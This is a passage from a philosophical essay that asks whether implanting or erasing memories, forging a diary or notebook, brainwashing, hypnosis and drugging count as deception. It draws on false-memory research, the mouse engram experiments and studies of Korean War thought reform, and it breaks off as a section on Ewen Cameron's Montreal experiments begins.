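| Implants only a false belief | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Implants an apparent memory, from which Ben draws a false conclusion | Deception | Deception, if the apparent memory is evidence | Not deception |
| Erases a true memory and leaves Ben merely ignorant | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
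| Erases a true memory so that Ben draws a false conclusion | Deception | Deception, if what remains is evidence that Andrew brought about | Not deception |
| Forges an entry in Ben's diary, which Ben believes | Deception | Deception | Deception |

### Whether a bare belief would last

In the standard case, the surgeon gives his patient a belief and nothing else. Ben's belief that there are vampires in England might not last long on its own. If he wondered why he held it, he wouldn't remember learning it, and most of what he believes about death would count against it.

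Levy and Mandelbaum give a more general reason for doubt in *The Powers that Bind*, where they argue that people can't believe something just by deciding to. At the moment she formed the belief, a person would have to either forget that she held it only because she had decided to, or change her view of the evidence so that the belief seemed justified. Nobody can do either directly, but people can try roundabout methods. They could hit themselves on the head with a brick, hoping that the amnesia removes the memory of the decision but not the belief. People who follow Pascal's advice and spend long enough among believers will remember what they did, but may come to see the evidence differently.

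Levy and Mandelbaum discuss people who change their own beliefs, and they set brain stimulation aside as science fiction. Ben's case is easier in one respect, because he never decided to believe in vampires and so has no decision to forget. If he was unconscious throughout, he doesn't remember the operation either. But he still views the evidence as he did before. A surgeon who wanted the belief to last would probably have to weaken Ben's reasons for rejecting vampires or give him an apparent reason to believe in them. An implanted memory would work well as an apparent reason.

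The surgeon also has to do more than make Ben ready to say "yes". Levy and Mandelbaum point out that merely adopting a policy of relying on a claim doesn't make someone any more surprised when it turns out to be false. If Ben said that there were vampires in England but shrugged at proof that there weren't, Andrew would have installed at most part of a belief.

Dull beliefs are easier to sustain. Someone who knows that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia has probably forgotten where she learned it, and this doesn't bother her. If Andrew made Ben believe that the capital was Riga, Ben would assume he had picked this up somewhere, and few of his other beliefs would count against it. The argument from instability therefore applies much better to beliefs about vampires than to beliefs about capitals, and it can't show that every implanted belief needs support.

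Preservationism is one account of how people can reasonably hold beliefs whose source they have forgotten. It holds that a belief which was justified at first stays justified for as long as memory retains it, unless there is reason to doubt it. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) calls this view an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues against it. Preservationism gives no support to Ben's belief about Riga, because he never had a justified belief for his memory to preserve. But he can't tell, because that belief seems to him just like his belief that Paris is the capital of France.

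### Whether an apparent memory is evidence

In the churchyard version, Ben reasons from an apparent memory of the figure. He considers whether it could have been a student in fancy dress, decides that it couldn't, and concludes that there are vampires in England. Andrew planned all of this. If the apparent memory is evidence, Andrew meets every condition in Mahon's definition. The evidence view would then imply that some surgery is deception, even though it seemed to explain why surgery isn't.

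Philosophers disagree about whether seeming to remember something gives a person reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, John Pollock held that it gives prima facie justification, which is enough unless there is some reason for doubt. Some philosophers explain why this might be so by appealing to what remembering is like, and others by appealing to the way an apparent memory can persist despite evidence that it is wrong. Robert Schroer gives a less direct explanation, that seeming to remember something gives you reason to think you once believed it justifiably, and so reason to believe it now.

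Those explanations apply to Ben as much as to anyone with a sound memory. His experience is the same as that of someone who really saw a figure in a churchyard, and he has no reason to suspect surgery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* likewise allows that memory may justify a belief even when the person only seems to remember.

Reliabilists, who hold that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to truth, may disagree. Ben's belief may be justified if the process is trusting one's own memories, which is usually reliable, but not if it is trusting whatever a surgeon has put there, which is not. Reliabilists would have to say which description of the process determines whether the belief is justified.

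This dispute matters less to Andrew's case than it seems to. The evidence view doesn't require good evidence, since people can be deceived by a badly spelled scam email. Even if implanted memories justify nothing, Ben treats his as a reason and bases his belief on it. The important question for the evidence view is whether the apparent memory is separate from the belief, so that the belief can be based on it.

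This is doubtful for remembered facts. Seeming to remember that Riga is the capital of Estonia is hard to distinguish from believing it when the question comes up. Teroni reports in *On Seeming to Remember* that philosophers have argued convincingly against using such seemings to justify judgements about remembered facts. A defender of the evidence view can use this to explain why Andrew gives Ben no evidence when he implants only the belief about Riga, even though the belief later comes to mind like any other remembered fact.

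Memories of events are different. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher describe a painter who paints a farmyard he thinks he invented. He actually saw it as a child, and the painting is accurate because of what he saw. Whether or not he is remembering the farmyard, he has a detailed image of it without believing that it exists. Ben could likewise have the image of the figure and think it came from a film. Because he can have the image without the belief, it makes sense to say that he bases the belief on the image.

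### Replies open to the evidence view

Evidence arguably doesn't have to come from outside the victim's head, though someone who holds Mahon's or Fallis's view could insist that it does. Andrew plainly deceives Ben if he projects a hologram among the gravestones and Ben is convinced by it. He could instead swap Ben's contact lenses for a pair that display the same figure, or stimulate Ben's optic nerve so that he seems to see it. Ben would have the same experience each time and reason from it in the same way, so it would be odd if Andrew were no longer deceiving him just because the equipment was past the surface of the eye. And if stimulating Ben's optic nerve one night can give him evidence, it is hard to see why stimulating his memory the next morning can't.

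A stricter theory of evidence doesn't help much either. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is all and only what the person knows. Ben didn't see a pale figure, so he doesn't know that he saw one, but he knows that he seems to remember seeing one and can reason from that.

A defender would do better to appeal to Mahon's requirement that deceiving involve the victim's agency. Ben uses his eyes and attention to see a hologram, but he does nothing to acquire the implanted memory. The defender could therefore require that victims acquire the evidence through their own faculties, as well as reason from it. This would exclude both the implanted memory and the stimulated optic nerve. The distinction is clear, but it needs its own defence, because Mahon's requirement doesn't specify when the victim's agency must be involved, and Ben exercises his when he rules out the student in fancy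 dress.

Another possible reply is that people don't treat their memories as evidence at all. Ben simply believes he was in a churchyard, without inferring it from his mental image of one. This may be right, but the same is true of sight. When Evelyn looks at the fake rabbit in her garden, she doesn't infer from its appearance that it is a rabbit, but Barnes, who accepts the evidence requirement, still counts her as deceived.

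The reply also accounts for only one of the two false beliefs Ben has acquired, that he saw a pale figure in a churchyard and that vampires live in England. Even if he takes the memory at face value, he infers from it that vampires exist. A defender who relied on this reply would have to say that Andrew deceived Ben about vampires but not about having seen the figure. That is a strange result, although it matches the difference between what Andrew implanted and what Ben inferred.

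The simplest course is to accept that the churchyard operation is deception. This means giving up the general rule that "you can't deceive someone by surgery". The evidence view allows this, because it distinguishes people who have been given a misleading reason from people who have been given no reason, and Ben has now been given a misleading one. Experiments on false memories provide a further argument for counting the operation as deception.

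### False memories produced by suggestion

Psychologists can give people apparent memories without touching their brains. In a 2015 study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter repeatedly interviewed students about a crime the students had supposedly committed in early adolescence. None of them had committed it, but Shaw and Porter classified 70% as having a false memory of it. Wade and colleagues objected that this figure included people who had only speculated about what might have happened. They also got 70% when they used the original coding scheme. According to the World Economic Forum's *Remembering a murder you didn't commit* (2018), when they used a more traditional scheme, only 30% met the criteria for a false memory, and another 43% believed they had committed the crime but didn't remember it.

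The recoding distinguishes students who had an apparent memory from those who had only a belief. Andrew might implant either one. The students with only a belief still had the interviewer's word for it, so they don't show that a belief can last without any support.

Fabricated news can implant false memories on a larger scale. Raz (2024), in *Trust me, it's fake news*, describes a study of about 3,000 people in the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Researchers showed participants short news stories with photographs, some real and some invented, and asked how well they remembered each event. About half reported a false memory of at least one of two invented scandals, and more than a third reported a specific memory. Supporters of each side were more likely to "remember" an invented scandal about the other. Some participants may only have been guessing, since it is easier to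 say in a survey that you remember a news story than to describe a crime you committed.

Warnings don't reliably prevent the effect. The Irish participants reported false memories at almost the same rate after the researchers suggested that some of the stories might be fake. According to Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019), blatantly doctored photographs of the 2011 Royal Wedding and the 2012 Olympic torch relay led some viewers to overestimate the number of violent protesters and arrests, even though the photographs carried written disclaimers.

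Suppose one of Shaw and Porter's students at first rejects the interviewer's story that she threw a stone at another girl. A week later she seems to remember throwing it, and only then believes that she did. Surely the interviewer deceived her, since he told her a falsehood to make her believe it, and his telling her led her to believe it. But she bases her belief on the apparent memory, not on his word, which she had dismissed. If apparent memories aren't evidence, then he didn't give her the evidence on which she bases the belief, and the evidence view implies that he didn't deceive her. To avoid this, defenders of the view should say that the apparent memory is evidence and that the interviewer brought it about. They can then hardly deny that a surgeon who produces the same memory also brings about evidence.

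They could try to separate the two cases by requiring evidence at every step. The interviewer's story was evidence, even if poor, whereas the scalpel wasn't. But false-memory interviewers often also ask people to picture the supposed event, and picturing an event is no evidence that it happened. If the student's memory came mainly from picturing the event, it was formed in a way rather like Ben's.

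Her case is also a problem for Cohen, who requires that the victim take the communicated falsehood itself to justify the belief. The student doesn't, so on Cohen's view the interviewer has not deceived her, although his lie eventually led her to believe the falsehood.

Cohen's account has trouble with the implanted churchyard memory too. It implies that Andrew doesn't deceive Ben, because he communicates nothing to him. But Cohen also says that deceivers leave the victim's judgement working normally and mislead it by "feeding it the wrong data", which is exactly what Andrew does. The two parts of the account agree about the standard operation, where Ben makes no judgement, but conflict when the surgeon implants a memory instead.

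The conflict is sharper if Andrew implants an apparent memory of a conversation. Ben wakes up and seems to remember Andrew telling him over dinner that there are vampires, and he believes it because he trusts Andrew. Ben is now in the same position as the victim of a lie, and when he learns the truth he will make the same complaint, "You told me there were vampires." Andrew can answer that he never said that. On the convincing view, this answer clears him of deception, but many people will see it as a technicality.

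Ordinary usage may also favour calling such acts deception. A Financial Times article (2016) reports that people who were falsely told they had once drunk too much vodka said they were inclined to avoid it. Guests at a dinner discussed whether parents might put children off junk food by giving them a false memory of being sick, and some were uncomfortable with "the deception required". They were presumably imagining parents who tell their children a false story, so their reaction is weaker evidence that altering memory by surgery counts as deception.

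People can sometimes recover from these memories. The Next Web (2021) describes a study in which researchers gave people false memories of their own past, partly by having their parents vouch for the stories, and then undid most of the false memories. True memories did not disappear in the same way. If Ben learned about the operation, he might also stop trusting what he seemed to remember, even if the pale figure kept coming to mind.

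### False memories in mice

Researchers have also altered memories by acting on the brain directly, though not in a way that could implant Ben's memory of an evening in the churchyard. In the best-known experiment, published in 2013, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at MIT used mice in which the brain cells that recorded a memory also produced channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes cells respond to light. According to Mental Floss' *The Science of Implanting False Memories*, the mice first explored a chamber where nothing bad happened. The next day the researchers put them in a second chamber and gave them a mild electric shock while shining light into their brains to reactivate the memory of the first chamber. When the researchers returned them to the first chamber, the mice froze in fear.

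Two other results suggest that the new association behaved like a memory. The mice also froze in the second chamber, where they had actually received the shock, but less than mice that had received it without the light. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists plant false memories in the brains of mice*, the false memory seemed to compete with the genuine one. Activity also rose in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, after the mice recalled the false memory, as it does after they recall a real one. The neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum, who wasn't part of the team, said in MIT's *Neuroscientists plant false memories in the brain* that the work showed "a true functional engram", a physical trace of a memory in the brain.

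The researchers linked a shock to a place that the mice already remembered, rather than giving them a memory of a new place. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues created both halves of the association artificially. They simultaneously stimulated the cells that normally respond to a particular smell and brain pathways involved in reward or aversion. The mice later approached or avoided the real smell, depending on the pathway stimulated, although they had never encountered it before.

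Mice can't report what they seem to remember. A mouse that freezes may have something like an apparent memory of a shock, a belief that the chamber is dangerous, or only a feeling of fear when it is there. The traditional definition covers animals that have beliefs, so by that definition the MIT team deceived its mice if they believed the chamber was dangerous. On the evidence view, the answer would depend on whether the mice had an apparent memory and were relying on it, which freezing can't reveal. The experiments make the surgeon example less far-fetched, but they don't show which of his operations matches what the team did to the mice.

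### Erased memories and negative deception

Chisholm and Feehan count erasing a true memory as deception, of a kind they call negative, even if it doesn't have to create a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deception gives the example of deliberately distracting someone who tends to forget things permanently when distracted. In the film *Men in Black* (1997), agents use a device called a neuralyzer to erase the memories of people who have seen aliens.

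Mahon replies, as he does about the hidden newspaper, that ignorance is not error. He applies this to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), in which a clinic called Lacuna erases clients' memories of a past relationship and of visiting the clinic. He holds that the staff make their clients ignorant but don't deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas didn't use the word "deception" for hiding the truth.

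In *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?*, Fallis treats deceiving people as one way of making or keeping them ignorant. His example is James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, who answered "No sir" when asked in Congress whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper meant to keep people ignorant of the surveillance by getting them to believe it wasn't happening. The philosopher Rik Peels calls this kind of ignorance disbelieving ignorance. Erasing someone's memory can make them ignorant of a fact without making them disbelieve it, so it can keep people ignorant without deceiving them.

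However, the films don't illustrate mere ignorance very well. In *Men in Black*, the agents follow the flash with a cover story, which is an ordinary lie to someone who can no longer contradict it. In *Eternal Sunshine*, Lacuna has erased Joel's and Clementine's memories of each other, so when they meet again they falsely believe they are strangers. Mahon's reply doesn't rule out deception here, since he says that making someone ignorant isn't deceiving them "at least if it results in no false belief".

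Gaps in memory often lead to false beliefs, because people treat not remembering something as evidence that it didn't happen. This evidence is stronger when they would be more likely to remember, just as the auditor's silence was stronger evidence than the neighbour's because she was more likely to speak up. Joel would almost certainly remember someone he had dated, so not remembering Clementine gives him good reason to think they never dated. He could easily forget a report of a distant earthquake, so not remembering one gives him almost no reason to think he never heard one. Mahon's reply therefore works for trivia, but erasing the memory of a love affair normally leaves a person mistaken about his own life.

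On the evidence view, Lacuna may then have brought about misleading evidence, but to deceive the client it must also intend her to be mistaken. The false belief may be only a side effect of relieving her pain, since a client who woke up thinking "I paid to forget somebody, but I don't know who" would have got most of what she wanted. But the clinic also erases the visit, and in the film it sends cards to the client's friends asking them not to mention the relationship. Those precautions make sense if it wants its clients to think that there was nobody to forget.

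The clients ask for all this, which makes it less clear who the deceiver is. Joel wants his future self to believe something false and hires Lacuna to make that happen. This looks like self-deception carried out by someone else. It avoids one of the usual paradoxes of self-deception, because Joel never has to know the truth and believe the falsehood at the same time.

Andrew has no such excuse if he erases Ben's memory of meeting the actor. Ben still accurately remembers a pale figure in a churchyard, but without the explanation he concludes that he saw a vampire. Here, too, the operation only removes a true memory, yet Ben ends up with the same false belief that a lie would have given him. This is much like handing someone a letter about a vampire attack while withholding the later note that admits it was a hoax. Andrew hasn't created the misleading evidence, so on a strict reading of Mahon's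 definition he hasn't deceived Ben. On the broader version of the evidence view, which also counts leading a victim to misleading evidence, he probably has, because he arranged for Ben to have one memory without the other.

### Otto's notebook

People also keep memories outside their heads. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, he also believed it before he looked it up.

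Suppose Andrew changes "53rd" to "51st" while Otto is asleep. Most people would call this a forgery. Otto reads the false entry, believes it, and walks to the wrong street, so Andrew has deceived him on the traditional definition and the evidence view. It should also count as deception on the convincing view, since the entry states a falsehood and Otto believes it because he reads it. Cohen would only have to accept that a person can communicate a falsehood to a reader who thinks he wrote it himself.

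If Clark and Chalmers are right about the notebook, though, Andrew has also done something like surgery, because changing the entry directly changed one of Otto's beliefs. Before Otto reads the entry, he has a false belief and no evidence for it, like the Ben who believes that Riga is the capital of Estonia. At that point, Andrew has already deceived him on the traditional definition, but not yet on the evidence view.

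The difficulty grows when Otto opens the notebook in the morning. Clark and Chalmers deny that he believes only that the address is in the notebook and then learns the address by reading. They think this description adds a pointless step, like saying that Inga consults her memory to find out what she believes. On their account, Otto's reading is a kind of recalling. If what a person seems to recall can't be evidence, then Andrew's forgery gives Otto no evidence even when he reads it, and the evidence view implies that forging a line in a sick man's notebook isn't deception. A defender of the evidence view could treat that as a reason to reject the extended mind. But if apparent memories can be evidence, Otto has misleading evidence whether he is reading or remembering, so the evidence view avoids the problem without settling where the mind ends. The written line is clearly separate from the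 belief, unlike a seeming memory that Riga is the capital of Estonia.

Clark and Chalmers considered counting an entry in Otto's notebook as a belief only if he had consciously accepted it in the past. The genuine entries are there because he once consciously accepted them, but he never accepted the forged "51st". Under this condition, the false address would be planted evidence and not part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require past acceptance, partly because people might be able to acquire beliefs through memory tampering.

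Andrew could also tear the page out. Otto would then look for the address, fail to find it, and ask somebody. He would have lost a true belief without gaining a false one. But if the page recorded a £500 loan to Andrew, Otto would probably conclude that Andrew owed him nothing, since Otto writes everything down.

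## Brainwashing, hypnosis and drugs

Andrew can forge a line in Otto's notebook in a minute, but indoctrination takes months and combines many methods. The people who carry it out argue, lie, withhold news, threaten their victims and keep them awake. Lying is plainly deception, while keeping someone awake is more like drugging him, so it is hard to say whether the whole process counts as deception.

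### Where the word came from

The American journalist Edward Hunter made the word "brainwashing" famous in a newspaper article in September 1950. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America*, he claimed that Mao Zedong's army was using ancient techniques to turn the Chinese into mindless automatons. Pick's *The history of brainwashing* notes that Hunter, who had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA, did not invent the word. Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, found newspapers from early 1950 that used it for a Chinese Communist practice of publicly confessing one's faults.

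The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton traced Hunter's word "brainwashing" to the Chinese *hsi nao*, "wash brain". The programme, officially called "thought reform", consisted of confession and re-education. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, complained that people soon applied "brainwashing" to almost anything Communists did. One American returned from Moscow saying that the Russians were brainwashing pregnant women to prepare them for natural childbirth. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* also criticised the word for suggesting secret knowledge of drugs and hypnosis.

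### How many people changed their beliefs

After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners refused to go home and 4,418 returned, according to the Korean War Educator, a website about the war. Those who refused were less than half of one per cent. By the 1960s all but two of them had come home, according to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*. These figures are only a rough guide to belief, because a man might stay for fear of punishment at home, or go home converted. The Chinese army had also largely stopped trying to convert American prisoners by the middle of 1951.

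Many more prisoners collaborated. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army, concluded that most of them had at some time done things "which seemed to them trivial" but which the Chinese could use (quoted in Global Dashboard). *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports that most of this collaboration involved no change of ideology. The Chinese had controlled the prisoners' social life effectively but had little success in changing their minds.

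The Air Force studied its own men separately. Of the 235 airmen whom the Chinese returned, about half had faced attempts to extort false confessions. The sociologist Albert Biderman ranked the possible responses, from ridiculing the accusation to accepting it as literally true. He reports in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* that nobody went as far as accepting it. Men who faced persistent pressure responded in ways between these extremes. Some confessed and then retracted, and others wrote deliberately contradictory confessions.

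Civilians in Chinese prisons went through a more intense programme, and some came out insisting that they had been spies and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners in Hong Kong shortly after their release. Three or four years later he counted only one of them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, as a successful convert. Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest, although Lifton thought none had entirely shaken off the picture of themselves they had acquired in prison.

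Schein and colleagues studied 15 civilians and found a similar range. Some had confessed without believing any of it. A few sincerely held Communist views when they were released but gave them up within a year, as they began to check what they had learned in prison. A very small group kept a new outlook for longer and worried about their own selfishness or snobbery, but even they did not transfer their loyalty to the Communist Party.

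Neither group was a representative sample. Lifton also interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals, but all of them had left the mainland, and he describes them as failures of thought reform. His interviews therefore cannot show how many people inside China the programme convinced.

### Whether brainwashing is a distinct process

Biderman thought his most important finding was that there was "nothing new or spectacular" about what the Chinese did. Police and inquisitors had used the same methods for centuries. The interrogators succeeded about as often as one would expect from their skill and persistence, and they tripled their success with practice.

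Other sceptics have objected to the word's later use against new religious movements. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing* calls brainwashing a "putative psychotechnology", and another encyclopedia article, also titled *Brainwashing*, describes the term as a social weapon against unpopular groups. People who tried to "deprogram" cult members used one of Lifton's chapters, and he heard that cult leaders were studying the same chapter, supposedly to help their groups avoid the patterns it described.

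Lifton agreed with the sceptics that nobody had an irresistible method of controlling minds. But he thought the Chinese programme was more organised and comprehensive than its predecessors, and that its power came from combining force with a moral appeal. The officials who ran it described prisons as "hospitals for ideological reform" and apparently meant it. He and Biderman disagree less than they seem to, because it can be useful to have a word for a combination of methods even if the methods are old.

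Evidence from China suggests that brainwashing doesn't work by a single mechanism that bypasses reasoning. Schein and colleagues found that prisoners who knew Chinese well were easier to influence. One man found the pressure much worse after he learned the language in prison, and others protected themselves by "forgetting" their Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to imply such a mechanism by grouping brainwashing with neurological engineering, but surgery would work whether or not the patient understood the surgeon's language.

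The captors' credibility mattered too. Soldiers arrested one medical missionary for espionage because they took his staplers for telegraph keys and his transformer for a radio transmitter. He concluded that the Communists were hopeless, and nothing that happened to him in prison changed his mind.

### What each technique does to belief

If there is no single mechanism, each technique needs its own classification. The table assumes that the captors know a claim is false and want the prisoner to believe it.

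| Technique | Main effect | Traditional definition | Evidence view | Convincing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of information | Gives the prisoner misleading evidence | Deception | Deception | Deception, if the captors state or imply a falsehood |
| Isolation | Removes people who could correct him | Deception, if it causes the belief | Usually not deception | Not deception |
| Exhaustion | Impairs his judgement | Deception, if it causes the belief | Not deception | Not deception |
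| Threat and reward | Change what he says and does | Not deception, unless he comes to believe the claim | Not deception | Not deception |
| Forced confession | Changes what he says, and sometimes what he seems to remember | Deception, if he comes to believe it | Deception, if he treats the memory as evidence | Deception, if he believes what the captors told him |
| Repetition | Makes a claim familiar, or makes it seem widely accepted | Deception | Deception, if he treats the agreement as evidence | Unclear |

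Control of information is the method closest to ordinary fraud. A prisoner who sees only newspapers his captors chose may reason well and still reach false conclusions. This may be why some of the civilians Schein studied changed their minds so soon after release, when they could read other newspapers.

Isolation mainly deprives a prisoner of support and makes him depend on his interrogator. But captors can also use it to create evidence. Suppose they hold back his wife's letters so that he will think she has left him. If he takes her silence as a sign that she has, they have deceived him on the evidence view. Cohen would count this as deception only if they had communicated a falsehood, and they may never have mentioned her.

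Exhaustion is different because it doesn't communicate anything. One of Lifton's subjects, a priest he calls Father Luca, stood in chains while his cellmates took turns keeping him awake. He estimated that he slept for 16 hours in four weeks, about 34 minutes a night. Eventually he could no longer tell real events from imaginary ones. Lack of sleep affected how he weighed things, much as Carla's drug affected Ben.

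Threats and rewards often affect only behaviour. Biderman describes interrogators making prisoners stand at attention, in one extreme case day and night for a week with only brief rests. He thought this worked better than beating because the immediate source of the pain was the prisoner's own body, so he seemed to be fighting himself. Such pain gives a prisoner a strong reason to sign a confession but no reason to believe it. If the captors publish the confession, they may, on all three views, deceive its readers without having deceived the prisoner. The airmen who planted contradictions in their confessions were trying to prevent readers from being deceived.

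A forced confession can still turn into a belief. Global Dashboard describes how the Chinese asked prisoners to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to discuss it with a group or read it on the radio. The faults may all have been real, so a prisoner who came to take them more seriously did not necessarily acquire a false belief.

Father Luca confessed to more than his judge had suggested. The judge asked whether the radio in Luca's storeroom was a receiver or a sender, which implied that there was a radio. There was no radio, but Luca said there was. When the judge asked where he had moved it, Luca made up an "Ironwall Street" and soon had a clear picture of the street, the house and the back room where the radio stood. On the convincing view, the judge's question about the radio was enough to communicate a falsehood, but the judge had said nothing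 about a street. According to Biderman, interrogators seldom told prisoners what they were supposed to confess, so the prisoners had to invent the details. If a prisoner comes to believe a detail he invented, it is hard to explain on the convincing view how anyone deceived him about it.

Repetition can work in two ways. A claim may come to seem true just because it is familiar, though familiarity is poor evidence at best. A prisoner may also reason that so many people can't all be wrong. Suppose that each of his eight cellmates would be twice as likely to accuse a guilty man as an innocent one. If they judge independently, he should multiply the odds of his guilt by 2⁸, or 256. If all eight are repeating what the cell chief said, he should only double the odds. Captors who stage the agreement and hide its source give him false evidence. Some prisoners saw through this, including one of Schein's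 subjects, who knew that his cellmates were playing roles because he was playing one too.

### Captors who believe what they say

The assumption behind the table is often false. Schein and colleagues concluded that interrogators and judges were often sincere. These officials took it for granted that the government would not have arrested an innocent man, and a judge who suspected that a prisoner was confessing just to please him would probably have been outraged. Like the doctor who recommended a useless treatment in good faith, a sincere interrogator, however brutal his methods, is not deceiving anyone under the traditional definition, or under Carson's or Mahon's.

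This excuse would not cover a judge who believed that a prisoner had harmed the Chinese people in some general way but did not believe the particular charges he made. If the prisoner came to accept one of those charges, the judge would have deceived him about it.

Some converted prisoners also may not have acquired a false belief. The Chinese authorities counted looking something up in a public library for a Western embassy as espionage, so a prisoner who came to say "I was a spy" might mean only that he had done such things, which was true. Another of Schein's subjects remembered finding a man who had starved to death on a friend's doorstep in 1948, and being annoyed that it had spoiled his morning. In prison he came to think that he had been selfish, which may have been true.

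### Whether the whole process has one answer

Whether brainwashing counts as deception can vary even within one month of one man's imprisonment, as Father Luca's case shows. His cellmates argued that since he knew foreign languages, he must have written letters for another priest, Father C, whom the judge suspected of spying. He became convinced that he had written two or three. If the cellmates knew this was false, they deceived him on the traditional definition and probably on the convincing view, and also on the evidence view if he relied on their argument. If they believed he had written the letters, they only misled him.

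The cellmates then insisted that a man who wrote letters for an organisation must be its secretary. Luca accepted the title but never really believed it, so nobody deceived him about that. He half believed in the radio, which he pictured vividly while keeping some sense that it was untrue.

He also thought he heard an official release a priest from the next cell, and he coughed to let the priest know he was there. A year later he still believed this firmly enough to confess to the cough. He learned only in Hong Kong that the Chinese had never arrested the priest. His captors had caused this false belief by keeping him awake, but they had not intended it, so it was not deception under any definition that requires intention.

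The question of whether brainwashing is deception therefore has no single answer. Defenders of the traditional definition can answer it most simply, because they don't have to separate the effects of lies from those of sleep deprivation. But even they must exclude cases in which the airmen complied without believing what they were told, or the captors believed it themselves.

Someone might prefer to judge the whole process by its main method, as we do with other mixed acts. If a robber lies to get through the front door and then takes the money at gunpoint, we call the whole act a robbery. Similarly, it is reasonable to say that captors deceived a prisoner if they mostly fed him false news and once kept him up late, but "deceived" would be a poor description if they mostly beat him.

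This works when one method has much more effect than the other, but it fails when each method's effect depends on the other. Suppose an argument alone would persuade 2% of rested prisoners. Exhaustion alone would persuade nobody, because it doesn't give them anything to believe. Together they would persuade 40%. The argument seems dominant because nobody would hold the belief without it, but exhaustion also seems dominant because it made the argument 20 times as effective. More precise measurements would not settle which one is dominant.

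Judging the whole treatment by its main method also hides differences that matter to the prisoner. If Luca's treatment was mainly exhaustion, this approach would imply that nobody deceived him, even if his cellmates knowingly lied to him about the letters. It is more accurate to ask separately whether each belief came from deception, and to use "brainwashing" for the campaign as a whole.

### Hypnosis

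A hypnotist uses words, as a liar does, but the subject may not assess them as he would an ordinary statement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a suggestion, such as "you will experience no sensation in your arm", as a communication calling for a change in experience that seems involuntary.

A hypnotist's suggestion that someone's arm will go numb need not deceive anyone. If the arm goes numb, what he said was true, even though it became true partly because he said it.

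Suppose instead that a hypnotist tells Ben there is a vampire by the window. Hallucinations mostly occur in the 10 to 15% or so of people who respond strongly to suggestion, but Ben is one of them and he sees the vampire. If he concludes that vampires exist, the hypnotist has given him much the same evidence as a hologram would. This seems to be deception on the evidence view, but it may not be on the convincing view. Although the hypnotist told him a falsehood, Ben relies on what he saw, as the student with the false memory relied on what she seemed to remember.

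Suppose the hypnotist tells Ben that he will wake up believing in vampires and will forget the conversation. If this worked, the words would have caused Ben's belief without being his basis for it, just as the scalpel did. Only the traditional definition would clearly count this as deception. But hypnosis may not be able to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that popular accounts, and sometimes philosophers' accounts, wildly exaggerate its power.

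Highly suggestible people typically report a reduced sense of agency when they respond to hypnotic suggestions. This does not show that their agency is absent, because a person can feel that his arm is rising by itself while he listens to the hypnotist and understands every word. These reports therefore don't settle whether hypnosis meets Mahon's requirement that deceiving involve the victim's agency.

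Researchers also disagree about whether hypnosis is a distinct state of consciousness. The ritual that begins a session usually makes people only slightly more suggestible, and suggestions can work well without it. This suggests that the problem of words causing beliefs without giving reasons also arises outside hypnosis. The interviewers who got students to "remember" crimes may have relied on the same suggestibility.

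Some hypnotists also deceive in the ordinary way. In the late eighteenth century Franz Anton Mesmer claimed to heal people by passing a magnetic fluid between them. A team led by Benjamin Franklin found that patients responded because they believed they were receiving the fluid. If Mesmer believed in the fluid too, he misled them by mistake. An imitator who knew there was no fluid would have deceived his patients about it on all three views, even if they felt better afterwards.

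### Drugs

A drug doesn't communicate anything to the person who takes it. A drug that only impairs judgement, like Carla's, doesn't create a new belief by itself, though it can make a lie more likely to succeed.

A drug can also produce evidence. Suppose Andrew secretly puts a drug in Ben's dinner to make him sick, so that Ben will blame the restaurant's fish. Ben gets sick and concludes that the fish was bad. Andrew has acted directly on Ben's body, as a surgeon would, but food poisoning would also have made Ben sick, so his sickness is evidence that the fish was bad. On the evidence view, Andrew has deceived him. The convincing view again has difficulty counting this as deception, because Andrew has not communicated that the fish was bad.

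Giving someone a hallucinogen is like showing them the hologram if the giver wants them to mistake the hallucination for reality. Secrecy then matters a great deal, because Ben would have good reason to distrust a pale figure in the corner if he knew he had taken LSD, but not if Andrew had slipped it into his coffee. Andrew could not count on Ben's seeing a vampire rather than, say, wallpaper that seems to breathe, so he would probably have to talk about vampires first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that suggestion may play a part in people's responses to psychedelics, so here too the effects of the drug and the words would be hard to separate.

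### Ewen Cameron's experiments in Montreal

Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist who directed the Allan Memorial Institute, a hospital in Montreal, thought he could treat mental illness by breaking up a patient's existing habits of thought and building healthier ones. The treatment he tried there in the 1950s and early 1960s was much closer to the popular idea of brainwashing than anything Lifton found.

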